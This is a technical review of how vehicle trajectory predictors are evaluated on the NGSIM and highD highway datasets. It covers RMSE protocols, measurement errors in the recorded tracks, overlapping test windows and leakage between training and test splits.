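# Evaluating vehicle trajectory predictors on the NGSIM and highD highway datasets: what RMSE results can and cannot show

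## What does a trajectory predictor do, and how is it usually tested on highway data?

A trajectory predictor is a model that takes the recent positions of vehicles and outputs their likely positions over the next few seconds. Automated cars need these forecasts because braking and changing lanes take time. Altché and de La Fortelle (2018), in *An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction*, note that without them a fully automated car generally has to drive very conservatively around other vehicles. Researchers have tested many highway predictors by running them on recordings of real traffic from two public collections, NGSIM and highD, and reporting the root mean squared error (RMSE), a kind of average distance in metres between a vehicle's predicted and actual positions.

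### From perception to planning

Engineers have traditionally divided an automated car's software into stages. Perception uses camera, radar and laser data to identify the objects around the car and measure how they are moving. Prediction estimates how those objects will move next. Planning picks the car's own path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. The driverless-car company Waymo describes its system in this order, and its prediction stage covers the "many possible paths" other road users may take.

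An automated car is driving in the left lane of a highway. Ahead of it, in the right lane, another car is closing on a slow lorry. The predictor has to estimate the future path of this second car, called the target vehicle. Its driver can brake and stay behind the lorry, or pull out in front of the automated car. The perception system supplies the tracks of the target, the lorry and everything else nearby over the last few seconds. If the predictor gives pulling out a substantial probability, the planner can slow down early and open a gap. If it gives pulling out almost no probability, the automated car holds its speed and has to brake hard when the target cuts in. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes the planner as using predictions to exclude paths that could end in a collision and select a safe one from the rest.

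Researchers usually represent each vehicle as a point with one coordinate along the road and one across it. A typical model uses five positions per second. The observed past, called the history, usually lasts 3 seconds (15 positions per vehicle). The future to be predicted, called the horizon, usually lasts 5 seconds (25 positions). Histories in research datasets are cleaner than those a car would have on the road. Abdel Madjid and colleagues consider this the main limitation of models that use only vehicle tracks, because developers train them on tracks they treat as error-free, whereas on-board sensors produce noisy tracks with gaps.

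Some driving systems no longer have a separate prediction stage. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that are trained as a whole, from sensor data to driving path. One reason for this approach is that a stand-alone predictor may produce predictions that the planner cannot use well. Many of these systems still contain a recognisable prediction component, but it is trained to improve the final driving path.

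### The main kinds of predictor

The simplest predictor assumes that the target vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, it predicts a position 150 metres further on after 5 seconds. This constant-velocity baseline needs no training data, and on an open highway it is often nearly right. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) classes it with the physics-based models and considers them all reliable for less than a second, because they cannot anticipate a manoeuvre that has not begun or a driver slowing for the vehicle in front. In the lorry example, the baseline would predict that the target drives into the back of the lorry. Once the target had started to pull out, it would predict that the target keeps moving sideways at a steady rate, across the left lane and eventually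 off the road.

Learned models are meant to do better by using regularities found in thousands of recorded tracks. For several years the standard tool was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It takes in a vehicle's positions one time step at a time and updates an internal memory. At each step, three learned gates set how much of the old memory to drop, how much of the new input to store, and how much to pass on as output. After 3 seconds of history, the memory holds a compressed description of how the vehicle has been moving, and a second LSTM can use that description to predict future positions.

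An LSTM that receives only the target's own track has no information about the vehicles around the target. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) adds the neighbours' tracks. Its model runs an LSTM over the track of every vehicle within 90 feet ahead or behind, in the target's lane and the two beside it. It places the resulting descriptions in a grid of 13 rows by 3 lanes, with each row about one car length, and passes the grid through convolutional layers, which detect local patterns wherever they occur in the grid. In one of the paper's examples, the target is in a congested lane behind a braking vehicle while the lane to its right moves faster. The model gives a high probability to staying in the lane and braking, and a small probability to moving right, which grows as the adjacent vehicle pulls away and leaves room.

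Newer models often use attention, a mechanism that computes a weight for each piece of input and combines the pieces accordingly, so that training can settle which neighbours matter and how much. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, keep a grid of the Deo and Trivedi type and add attention on top. Their model has one further input, the path that the automated car itself intends to take. A planner could then try out several paths of its own and compare how the surrounding traffic would probably respond to each. (In their experiments a recorded vehicle plays the automated car, and its actual later path, thinned to one point per second, stands in for the plan.)

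The driver behind the lorry has two reasonable options, and a model that outputs a single path has to commit to one or land between them. If its training rewards a low average error, it will tend to land between them, on a car that drifts halfway over the lane marking and stays there. Hence multimodal prediction, in which the model offers several distinct futures. Deo and Trivedi use six manoeuvres: keeping the lane, changing left or changing right, each with or without braking. The model assigns every manoeuvre $m$ a probability and a forecast of its own, and the complete prediction is the weighted sum

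$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid X)\, P(Y \mid m, X)$$

where $X$ stands for the histories of the target and its neighbours and $Y$ for the target's future path. Each forecast is itself a spread of positions, a two-dimensional bell curve around a most likely point at every time step. Other models dispense with named manoeuvres and simply output a fixed number of candidate paths.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

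Researchers can test a predictor in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare its output with a fixed recording, so its predictions cannot change what the recorded drivers do. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) formally describes the recording as a planner that produces the same next state whatever the predictor outputs. If the predictor misses a car cutting in, the error rises by a few metres and the test moves on to the next case.

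In a closed-loop test, the predictor feeds a planner, the planner moves a simulated car, and the next prediction starts from wherever that car ends up. If the predictor misses the cut-in, the car brakes late and may collide, and either way the resulting scene is not in any recording. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes such a test, which paired predictors that already had open-loop scores with different planners to drive simulated cars.

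Closed-loop testing has its own difficulty, because the tester must decide how the other vehicles behave. If they are replayed from a recording, their positions are real but they do not react, as *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that uses replay, acknowledges. When four planners were run against replayed traffic in *AETHER* (2026), a testbed built from reconstructed scenes, 39 to 47% of the episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed vehicle ran into the back of the planner's car after it had left its recorded path. With simulated drivers that react, the collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 over 656 paired episodes, and the number that were its fault did not change significantly. *AETHER* did not test whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones. An earlier compromise, used by Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) in *Imitating Driver Behavior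 with Generative Adversarial Networks*, was to replay NGSIM traffic but have the replayed vehicles make an emergency stop when they were about to hit the simulated car from behind.

Open-loop tests avoid all this. They take few resources to run, and anyone with the same data and procedure can repeat them. But according to Guan and colleagues, they cannot measure how a driving system recovers from its own mistakes.

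### The usual highway test

The standard test on NGSIM and highD is open-loop. NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is a US Department of Transportation collection originally made for traffic simulation. Its highway data comes from video cameras on tall buildings beside US-101 in Los Angeles and I-80 in Emeryville, California. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues recorded highD, the German counterpart, with a camera drone hovering beside highways at six places around Cologne in 2017 and 2018, and extracted the vehicle tracks by computer vision (*The highD Dataset*, 2018). They intended it mainly for validating the safety of automated driving, and listed prediction models among its further uses.

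Deo and Trivedi use the usual form of the test, cutting the NGSIM tracks into 8-second windows. They give the model the first 3 seconds and compare its prediction for the remaining 5 with the recording. If a model predicts several futures, they calculate the RMSE from only the one it rates most probable. They report the error separately at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. For the constant-velocity baseline, it rises from 0.73 m at 1 second to 6.68 m at 5 seconds. They cite Kuefler and colleagues for the use of RMSE over a 5-second horizon.

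The format is still common. Westny, Olofsson and Frisk (2024), in *Toward Unified Practices in Trajectory Prediction Research on Drone Datasets*, tabulated the time settings of 15 studies on highD and similar drone recordings. Six used 3 seconds of history, a 5-second horizon and five positions per second, and no other combination appeared more than twice. Zhao and colleagues present their results on both NGSIM and highD in the five-row layout. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) calls RMSE on the most probable path the standard evaluation protocol for highD, and *SIREN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about traffic around emergency vehicles, labels one of its measures "NGSIM-style RMSE". *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) keeps the 3-second history and 5-second horizon on highD but compares models by displacement errors other than RMSE.

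Researchers had good reasons to use these data. They were freely available when much larger collections were not. Krajewski and colleagues mention a European project in which some 1,200 drivers covered more than 35 million kilometres, but whose data are not freely available to the public. Cameras filming from above also record every vehicle on the stretch of road, whereas sensors on a car miss vehicles hidden behind a lorry. Westny and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to tell whether poor predictions come from a weak model or from missing data.

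Highways are also geometrically simple. Traffic on a carriageway moves in one direction in marked lanes, with no crossings, traffic lights or pedestrians. So Deo and Trivedi could place the origin of their coordinates at the target vehicle, point one axis along the road, and do without a map. A newcomer can get a first model running without the extra components that city driving requires.

Deo and Trivedi call RMSE a "tangible measure" of accuracy, unlike their second score, the negative log-likelihood, which rates the whole predicted distribution but has no direct physical meaning. Most people can picture an error of 4 metres, which is about the length of a car. RMSE also gives a single number per time step, so researchers can compare a new model with older ones and claim an improvement.

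Altché and de La Fortelle, who worked on the US-101 recordings in the same year as Deo and Trivedi, warned that an aggregate error may suit the application poorly, because straight driving at constant speed is far more common in such data than lane changes and sudden acceleration. They had noticed their own network reacting late to some manoeuvres, which RMSE did not properly capture. For an automated car coming up on a lorry, a late reaction is the error that matters, but it can have little effect on an RMSE calculated over thousands of windows in which nobody changes lane. A lower RMSE on NGSIM or highD shows that a model more closely reproduced certain recordings of a few stretches of road. Further evidence is needed to establish whether it also indicates anything about other roads, how a car would drive using that model, or the risk of a crash.

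## What do NGSIM and highD contain, and how accurate are they?

Software estimated the vehicle positions in NGSIM and highD from video, so mistakes in the recorded positions count as prediction errors. The two datasets cover very different traffic, and NGSIM's positions are much less accurate than highD's.

### The cameras and the roads

The NGSIM researchers filmed eastbound I-80 on 13 April 2005 with seven synchronised cameras on a 30-storey building. The Federal Highway Administration's fact sheet *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) describes about 500 metres of road with six lanes and an on-ramp. On 15 June they filmed southbound US-101 with eight cameras on a 36-storey building. The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) describes about 640 metres of road with five main lanes, plus an extra lane between an on-ramp and an off-ramp. Each site supplied three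 15-minute periods, in the afternoon on I-80 and in the morning on US-101, covering the build-up of congestion and the peak. Custom software recorded every vehicle's position ten times a second.

Krajewski and colleagues recorded highD with one drone camera at a time, filming about 420 metres of road at 25 frames per second. Each pixel covered roughly 10 by 10 centimetres of the road surface. A neural network classified every pixel as vehicle or background, and software then drew a box around each cluster of vehicle pixels and linked the boxes across frames into tracks. The team made 60 recordings averaging 17 minutes, all between 8 am and 5 pm in sunny, windless weather, to get the clearest pictures and keep the drone steady. The dataset therefore contains no driving at night, in rain or in strong wind.

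The table gives their comparison of the two datasets, with NGSIM's frame rate added from the fact sheets.

| | NGSIM (I-80 and US-101) | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Recording time | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Sites | 2 | 6 |
| Length of road filmed | 500–640 m | 400–420 m |
| Lanes per direction | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Frames per second | 10 | 25 |
| Vehicles | 9,206 | 110,000 |
| Share of lorries | 3% | 23% |
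| Distance driven | 5,071 km | 45,000 km |
| Total driving time | 174 hours | 447 hours |
| Lane changes per vehicle | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Two of these figures are uncertain. The 23% lorry share comes from the text of the highD paper, but the paper's counts (20,000 lorries among 110,000 vehicles) give 18%. For NGSIM, *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008) reports 5,648 vehicles on I-80 and 6,101 on US-101, a total of 11,749, not 9,206.

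The datasets differ most in speed. The average speed, calculated as distance divided by driving time, is 29 km/h in NGSIM and 101 km/h in highD. No NGSIM vehicle averaged more than 75 km/h over its track, although the speed limit was 105 km/h. In highD, vehicles' average speeds cluster around 80 km/h, typical of lorries, and 120 km/h, typical of cars. Predictors are therefore tested mostly on queues in NGSIM and mostly on flowing traffic in highD.

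Vehicles in NGSIM and highD change lanes at almost the same rate, roughly 24 and 25 times per hour of driving. NGSIM has more than four times as many lane changes per vehicle, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute partly to its denser traffic and additional lanes, but its vehicles also stay in view far longer, about 68 seconds on average against 15 in highD. At these hourly rates, a vehicle changes lanes about once every two and a half minutes, so an 8-second window drawn at random from either dataset has only about a 5% chance of containing a lane change.

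### False movements in NGSIM

The fact sheets describe NGSIM's positions as precise. Thiemann and colleagues found that about 10% of the accelerations on I-80 and US-101 exceeded 3 m/s² in magnitude, and that recorded speeds tended to cluster around values about 0.7 m/s apart. Drivers do not all prefer the same speeds, so the researchers suspected that a processing step had caused the clustering.

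Small position errors become large acceleration errors through simple arithmetic. Speed is the difference between two positions divided by the time between them, and acceleration repeats the operation. If the position errors are independent, with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and the time step is $dt$, then Thiemann and colleagues' formulas give

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{2}\,dt}, \qquad \sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_x}{dt^2}$$

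for speed and acceleration. At ten positions per second, an error of one centimetre produces a speed error of 0.07 m/s and an acceleration error of 2.4 m/s², about as much as firm braking.

Besides random noise, NGSIM contains errors from how the video was processed. Most of the cameras filmed the road at an angle, so the NGSIM researchers mathematically stretched each picture into a flat map of the road and laid the maps end to end. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, re-examined the original I-80 video and found mistakes in both steps.

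Neighbouring camera views in NGSIM overlapped by between 1 and 4 metres, depending on the lane and the pair of cameras, but the NGSIM researchers assumed that each view began exactly where the previous one ended. As a result, the dataset counts the overlapping distance twice. Between the fifth and sixth cameras, for example, the overlap was 1.5 metres. If a car crosses this boundary at a steady 10 m/s and the processing spreads the extra distance over one second, its recorded speed rises to 11.5 m/s and then drops back. When Coifman and Li plotted the median speed of all vehicles against their position along the road, most lanes had a peak near each camera boundary, and median acceleration had peaks near most boundaries.

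The maps also differed in scale. Coifman and Li needed correction factors from 0.97 to 1.05 to make distances agree between neighbouring cameras. With a 3% mismatch, a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s appears to change speed by 0.3 m/s as it passes from one camera's view to the next, and the error lasts until it leaves the second view.

A flat map also assumes that every point on a vehicle is at road level. It therefore places the top of a lorry further from the camera than its wheels, and this displacement grows with distance. Resolution also worsens with distance, from about 15 cm of road per pixel near the building to almost 60 cm at the far ends of the site.

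The tracking software sometimes lost track of a vehicle altogether. Because an error of a metre is too small to see on a plot of a 100-metre track, *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (Coifman and Li, 2022) describes a way to subtract the vehicle's reported movement from the video. If the reported track is right, the vehicle then appears as a straight horizontal stripe, and any wobble in the stripe is a tracking error. For one lorry, the error in the reported position ranged from −1.2 to +7.3 metres within 80 metres of road. One vehicle is weak evidence of how common such errors are, but 7 metres is more than the constant-velocity baseline's RMSE at 5 seconds.

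Errors in sideways position can make two vehicles appear to be in the same place. Krajewski and colleagues describe cars driving side by side that the dataset assigns to a single lane, so an overtaking manoeuvre looks like a collision.

### Attempts at repair

In *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (2011), Punzo, Borzacchiello and Ciuffo systematically checked all the NGSIM data for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the frequencies present in the recorded motion, and consistency. A track is internally consistent if its speeds, summed over time, match the distance travelled. A platoon, or line of vehicles, is consistent if the gaps between its vehicles stay physically possible. Punzo later reported in *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (2014) that these checks found an impossible spacing at some point in 4.0 to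 12.4% of the pairs of leading and following vehicles.

Montanino and Punzo (2015), in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns*, repaired the data from the first I-80 period. In the raw data, 13% of accelerations exceeded 3 m/s² and 7% were decelerations harder than 5 m/s². Their procedure replaces the points that imply impossible accelerations, filters out noise, rebuilds any stretch that is still impossible, and filters again. Each rebuilt stretch must cover the right distance, stay within what a car can do, and leave a gap to the vehicle in front. Moving one vehicle can create a conflict with the next, and in one case the procedure had to make 53 vehicles consistent with one another. *Learning the smoothness of noisy curves with application to online curve estimation* (2020), a statistics paper, calls the procedure a benchmark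 among traffic engineers who analyse NGSIM.

Even a careful repair of this kind starts from the published positions. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that cleaning or interpolating those positions could not correct the errors. For example, when distance is counted twice at a camera boundary, a filter can turn a sudden jump of 1.5 metres into a gentle acceleration, but the recorded trajectory still includes 1.5 metres that the car never drove.

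These errors can be fixed by going back to the video, as Coifman and Li did for their 2024 paper. They tracked the vehicles again by hand, camera by camera, and aligned the views using a sharper aerial photograph from 2007. This removed the false peaks at the boundaries. Their version follows vehicles over a 14% longer distance. It also adds 472 vehicles (23%) to the original 2,034, because the NGSIM researchers had left out any vehicle already on the section when filming began or still there when it ended. However, the new data cover only the first of the three I-80 periods, about a sixth of NGSIM's highway recordings. Coifman and Li also re-tracked most vehicles only along the road and kept the original sideways positions, so the recorded lane-change times are unchanged.

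There is little sign that prediction researchers use either correction. Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, knew of the errors but built their test set with Deo and Trivedi's published code, which made their results comparable with earlier ones. *C2F-TP* (2024), a more recent paper, cites Deo and Trivedi as the source of NGSIM and dates the recordings to 2015 instead of 2005. A systematic count would be more convincing than these two examples. Punzo made one for traffic research and found that only 5 of 19 journal studies published between 2012 and mid-2014 had filtered the data at all. Researchers who switch to corrected tracks can no longer compare their results directly with the published NGSIM results, which is a strong reason not to switch.

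### How accurate is highD?

highD uses a single camera, so it has no boundaries between views, and it avoids NGSIM's worst errors. Krajewski and colleagues report that their network found about 99% of the vehicles in a set of validation images. The vehicle midpoints it produced differed from those in hand-drawn labels by less than 3 cm on average, both along and across the road.

This check misses some errors because people drew the labels on the same pictures that the network analysed. If the scale of a picture is slightly wrong, or perspective shifts a tall lorry outwards, the label and the network's box have the same error, so comparing them does not reveal it. The check also covers only detection in single images, before the software links the boxes into tracks and smooths them. For the smoothed tracks, the paper gives only a position error of about one pixel (10 cm).

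Two studies with similar equipment compared car positions estimated from drone images with measurements from instruments inside the car. *Vehicle Position Estimation with Aerial Imagery from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Kruber, Sánchez Morales and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean accuracy of 20 cm from heights of up to 100 metres. In *Accuracy Characterization of the Vehicle State Estimation from Aerial Imagery* (2020), Sánchez Morales, Kruber and colleagues used a satellite and inertial system accurate to about 1 cm and found a mean error of 19 cm in one of their worst test drives, in which the driver made the car skid. They calculated that uncorrected perspective alone could shift the estimated position of a vehicle near the corner of the picture by up to 63 cm when the drone hovers at 50 metres.

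These figures do not transfer directly to highD, because the test car never exceeded 50 km/h and the researchers lowered their video's resolution and used a different detection network. Still, the figures make an error of one or two decimetres more plausible than 3 cm. Much of that error may have little effect on a prediction test, because perspective displaces a vehicle by an amount that changes slowly as it drives, so its history and future shift by similar amounts. The error matters more for the gaps between vehicles.

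A different concern is that smoothing makes position estimates depend on later detections. Krajewski and colleagues refined each track with a Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, which first runs forwards in time, estimating each position from the detections up to that moment, and then runs backwards, revising each estimate using later detections. The monograph *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) treats this dependence on later observations as the essential difference between smoothing and filtering, and *TRACE* (2026), a paper about reconstructing physical fields, describes the backward pass as "propagating future evidence into past estimates".

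Using later detections to smooth a trajectory is sensible for recording what happened, but it may leak information about the future into a prediction test. Suppose a car begins to pull out just after the 3-second history ends. The smoother has used later detections to revise the last few positions in that history, which may now drift very slightly towards the next lane. A predictor could learn to recognise this drift, but a tracker in a real car has no later detections to use. This is an inference from the method, and Krajewski and colleagues report no measurement of the effect. It may be negligible, because with 25 accurate detections per second, each smoothed position should depend little on much later detections. Researchers could test this by running only the forward pass on the original detections and comparing the prediction errors.

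Correcting NGSIM does not avoid the problem, because these corrections use later points to estimate each position. Thiemann and colleagues recommend a moving average that weights earlier and later points equally, and Coifman and Li applied a Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother to their re-extracted tracks.

### The noise floor under RMSE

Mercat and colleagues point out that even perfect predictions would have a positive error on NGSIM, because the recorded positions are themselves wrong. If the recording errors average zero and are independent of the prediction errors, the two add as squares:

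$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{measured}}^2 = \text{RMSE}_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the recording noise. Punzo offers a rough value for $\sigma$ of 0.52 metres, the standard deviation of the differences between the raw and reconstructed positions across the first I-80 period. The value is rough because the reconstructed positions are not exactly the true ones.

For the constant-velocity baseline, Mercat and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.75 m at 1 second and 6.70 m at 5 seconds. Removing the noise gives

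$$\sqrt{0.75^2 - 0.52^2} = 0.54 \text{ m}, \qquad \sqrt{6.70^2 - 0.52^2} = 6.68 \text{ m}.$$

At 1 second, noise accounts for almost half of the squared error. At 5 seconds it accounts for less than 1%.

The noise also hides differences between good models. If two predictors had true errors of 0.30 and 0.20 m at 1 second, their measured errors would be 0.60 and 0.56 m, so an improvement of a third would look like one of 7%. *Maneuver-based Trajectory Prediction for Self-driving Cars Using Spatio-temporal Convolutional Networks* (2021) cites noise as the reason its model gained less over other models on NGSIM than on highD.

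The assumption of independence is too simple, however. If it held, no model could score below 0.52 m, but *Goal-based Neural Physics Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Model* (2024) lists an error of 0.42 m at 1 second for an earlier model, STDAN. Punzo found that the differences were correlated over time, so a car recorded half a metre too far forward is probably still too far forward a moment later. Predictors usually measure positions from the target's last recorded position, which cancels the shared part of the error. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the recording errors at the end of the history and at the predicted moment, the remaining variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. For illustration, a correlation of 0.9 would lower the minimum error from 0.52 to 0.23 m.

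At 5 seconds the example probably understates the noise instead, because Montanino and Punzo's reconstruction could not remove the distance counted twice at camera boundaries. A car at NGSIM's average speed covers about 40 metres in 5 seconds, and the I-80 site has six boundaries in less than 500 metres. Roughly half of the 5-second horizons there should therefore cross a boundary and gain between 1 and 4 metres of false travel. Even if this raised the noise to 1.5 m, the baseline's true error would still be 6.53 m. The effect would be larger for a model with a measured error of 3 m, whose true error would be 2.6 m.

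Noise may also explain part of the gap in prediction error between the two datasets. The 2021 paper reports errors at 1 second of 0.53 m on NGSIM and 0.10 m on highD, and subtracting Punzo's noise figure from the NGSIM error happens to leave 0.10 m as well. Over the whole horizon, Zhao and colleagues report average errors of 1.67 m on NGSIM and 1.06 m on highD. The traffic itself probably matters more for that gap. The *Goal-based* paper suggests that highD is easier to predict because its roads have fewer lanes and its lane changes cover shorter distances.

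On highD, an error of 0.10 m at 1 second equals the width covered by one pixel in the video. A model that lowers this error by another centimetre or two may be predicting the cars' motion better, or it may be reproducing the effects of the smoothing applied to their tracks.

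## How are the recordings cut into test cases and split?

To turn NGSIM or highD into a prediction test, researchers cut the recorded tracks into short windows, divide them into training and test sets, and often discard some. These choices can considerably change the same model's error on the same recordings.

### From tracks to windows

Deo and Trivedi slide an 8-second window (3 seconds of history and 5 of horizon) along each NGSIM track. A new window starts at each recorded position, a tenth of a second after the last, so a vehicle that stays in view for 60 seconds yields 521 windows. Within each window, they drop every second position to keep the model small, which leaves five per second. For testing, they set aside a quarter of the trajectories from each of the six 15-minute periods.

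Later papers usually also set aside a validation set for comparing versions of a model and tuning its settings, so that researchers need the test set only for the final result. *PiP* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2020) trains on 70% of the trajectories in each dataset, validates on 10% and tests on 20%. *X-TRACK* (Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn, 2025) uses the same proportions. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) divides its data 70/15/15 and shortens the windows to 7 seconds, with a 4-second horizon.

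A vehicle must stay in view for at least 8 seconds to contribute a window, and it contributes more windows the longer it stays. On highD, a lorry at 80 km/h takes about 19 seconds to cross the 420-metre road section. If a new window starts at every video frame, the lorry yields about 270 windows. A car at 120 km/h crosses in under 13 seconds and yields about 115. Each lorry therefore counts more than twice as much as each car in an RMSE calculated over all windows, and if a fifth of the vehicles are lorries, they supply over a third of the windows. On NGSIM, the slowest vehicles in the queue are overrepresented for the same reason. Researchers could remove this weighting by drawing the same number of windows from every vehicle.

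### How many independent cases are there?

Krajewski and colleagues report that a highD vehicle is visible for a median of 13.6 seconds. At 25 frames per second, a track of that length has 141 possible starting points for an 8-second window. Consecutive windows share 7.96 of their 8 seconds, and the track is too short to fit two windows that do not overlap.

The NGSIM test set that Mercat and colleagues built with Deo and Trivedi's code contains more than 1.5 million windows. They do not report how many vehicles are in the test set, but a quarter of NGSIM's vehicles would be between 2,300 and 2,900, depending on which published total is right. Each test vehicle therefore supplies roughly 500 to 650 windows.

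These windows are far from independent. If a driver brakes unexpectedly, the braking falls within the 5-second horizon of about 50 consecutive NGSIM windows, and the model's error is likely to be large in most of them. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent cases that would carry the same information as a set of correlated ones, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

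Here $n$ is the total number of windows, $m$ is the number per vehicle, and $r$ is the average correlation between the squared errors of two windows from the same vehicle. The denominator is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the average squared error. Every window counts as a separate case when $r$ is 0, but all the windows from one vehicle count as a single case when $r$ is 1.

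Suppose the test set contains 2,500 vehicles with 600 windows each, and $r$ is 0.3. The denominator is then $1 + 599 \times 0.3 = 180.7$, so the 1.5 million windows carry as much information as about 8,300 independent ones. On highD the correlation should be higher, because all the windows from one vehicle cover the same few seconds. If $r$ is 0.8, the median vehicle's 141 windows are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones. Both values of $r$ are illustrative, but researchers can estimate the true value for a given model by comparing the variation in its squared errors between vehicles with the variation within them.

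Most of the overlapping windows add very little information. If the researchers in the NGSIM example started a new window only every 5 seconds, they would have 12 per vehicle and 30,000 in total, which is 98% fewer. With the same $r$, the effective sample size would be about 7,000, about a sixth less than with all the windows.

The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, so treating the 1.5 million windows as independent makes the error bars about 13 times too narrow in this example. Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate error bars, draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the RMSE. This is repeated perhaps a thousand times to see how much the result varies. If researchers draw single windows, nearly every vehicle appears in every new test set, so the RMSE hardly changes and the error bars are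 again too narrow. They should instead draw whole vehicles, with all their windows. To compare two models, they should calculate both errors on the same draws and look at the difference.

Even vehicles are not fully independent, because one wave of braking can pass through dozens of cars in a queue, and a model that fails on the first may fail on the rest. Resampling entire recordings accounts for this dependence. highD has 60 recordings, enough for a reasonable estimate. NGSIM has only six 15-minute periods at two sites, so any error bars will be rough.

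### What the test set shares with training

A test is meant to show how a model performs on traffic it has not encountered. How well it does this depends on whether the researchers split the data by window, vehicle, block of time, recording or location. The table lists what the training and test sets can still have in common after each kind of split.

| Researchers split by | Same vehicles? | Same traffic at the same time? | Same recording? | Same road? |
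|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicle | As neighbours only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time block | No, if vehicles at the boundaries are removed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recording | No | No | No | Usually |
| Location | No | No | No | No |

Splitting by window causes the most leakage. If researchers start a window at every frame and randomly assign 70% of windows to training, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the windows adjacent to a test window is in the training set. On highD, an adjacent window shows the same car 0.04 seconds earlier or later, so the model has trained on almost the same trajectory it has to predict. Starting windows further apart reduces the leakage but does not remove it if the windows still overlap. Chugh and colleagues select a set of scenarios and then divide it 70:10:20, but they do not state whether all scenarios from one vehicle stay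 together.

Deo and Trivedi, Song and colleagues, and Asamoah and colleagues avoid this by dividing whole trajectories, so the model never trains to predict a test vehicle's future path. But test vehicles share the road with training vehicles, and the model receives neighbours' tracks as input. Suppose car B, a test vehicle, is following car A, a training vehicle, and A brakes hard. In training, the model had to predict A's braking from A's history. When tested on B, it receives that same history as a neighbour's track. If it has memorised what A did next, it has an unfair clue that B is about to brake. B's own movements may also have appeared in training, as a neighbour's track in A's windows.

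Almost every test vehicle is in this situation under a random vehicle split. If a quarter of the vehicles are held out, a test vehicle with six neighbours will have at least one training vehicle among them in 4,095 of 4,096 cases. How much a model gains from this is less clear. It has to identify A from 3 seconds of its track among thousands of similar ones, then infer how A's braking affects B. A large model that trains on the same windows many times is more likely to do this than a small one.

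Asamoah and colleagues' model predicts every vehicle in a scene of up to six, which makes it harder to keep each predicted vehicle in only one part of the split. They assign all windows from one "trajectory group" to the same part. To separate the vehicles completely, a group would have to include all the vehicles that ever share a scene. In dense traffic, those vehicles also share scenes with others, so the group would grow to cover much of the recording.

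Dividing the recording by time is a simpler way to handle neighbours. In dronalize, the software toolbox that accompanies their paper, Westny and colleagues cut each recording into ten equal blocks. They assign the blocks at random, about 80% to training and 10% each to validation and testing, and ensure that no vehicle appears in more than one of these sets. An average highD recording lasts 17 minutes, so a block lasts about 100 seconds, and few vehicles cross a boundary. They choose the blocks at random because traffic depends on the time of day, and a test set taken only from the end of each recording might contain unusual traffic.

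The drawback of scattering is that a test block in the middle of a recording always borders at least one training block, since only one of the other nine blocks is used for validation. If a slow lorry is holding up a lane or a queue is forming, the model trains on the same disturbance a minute earlier or later. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the test is for. An automated car can also observe the past few minutes of traffic, but it cannot train on the next few.

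*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits highD by whole recordings, using 1 to 45 for training, 46 to 50 for validation and 51 to 60 for testing. This keeps any vehicle or traffic jam from appearing in more than one set, but highD's 60 recordings come from only six sites, so many of them must show the same road. The training recordings supplied about 1,380 windows each and the test recordings only about 185 each, although the researchers applied the same selection rules to both. Their model predicts five vehicles driving one behind another, so the test recordings probably contained far fewer such groups. Testing on ten other recordings could therefore change the RMSE considerably.

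Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, separate training and test data most fully. Their model predicts whether a vehicle will change lane, but the split would work equally well for trajectories. They train on four of the six highD sites and test on the other two, so the test set shares no vehicles or roads with the training set. It still shares the country, recording equipment, fine weather and processing software. The validation data, 20% of the samples, come from the same four sites as the training data, though they report that no vehicle appears in more than one part. The roads shared by training and validation do not make the test error too low, but they could lead the researchers to choose settings that suit those four sites better than others.

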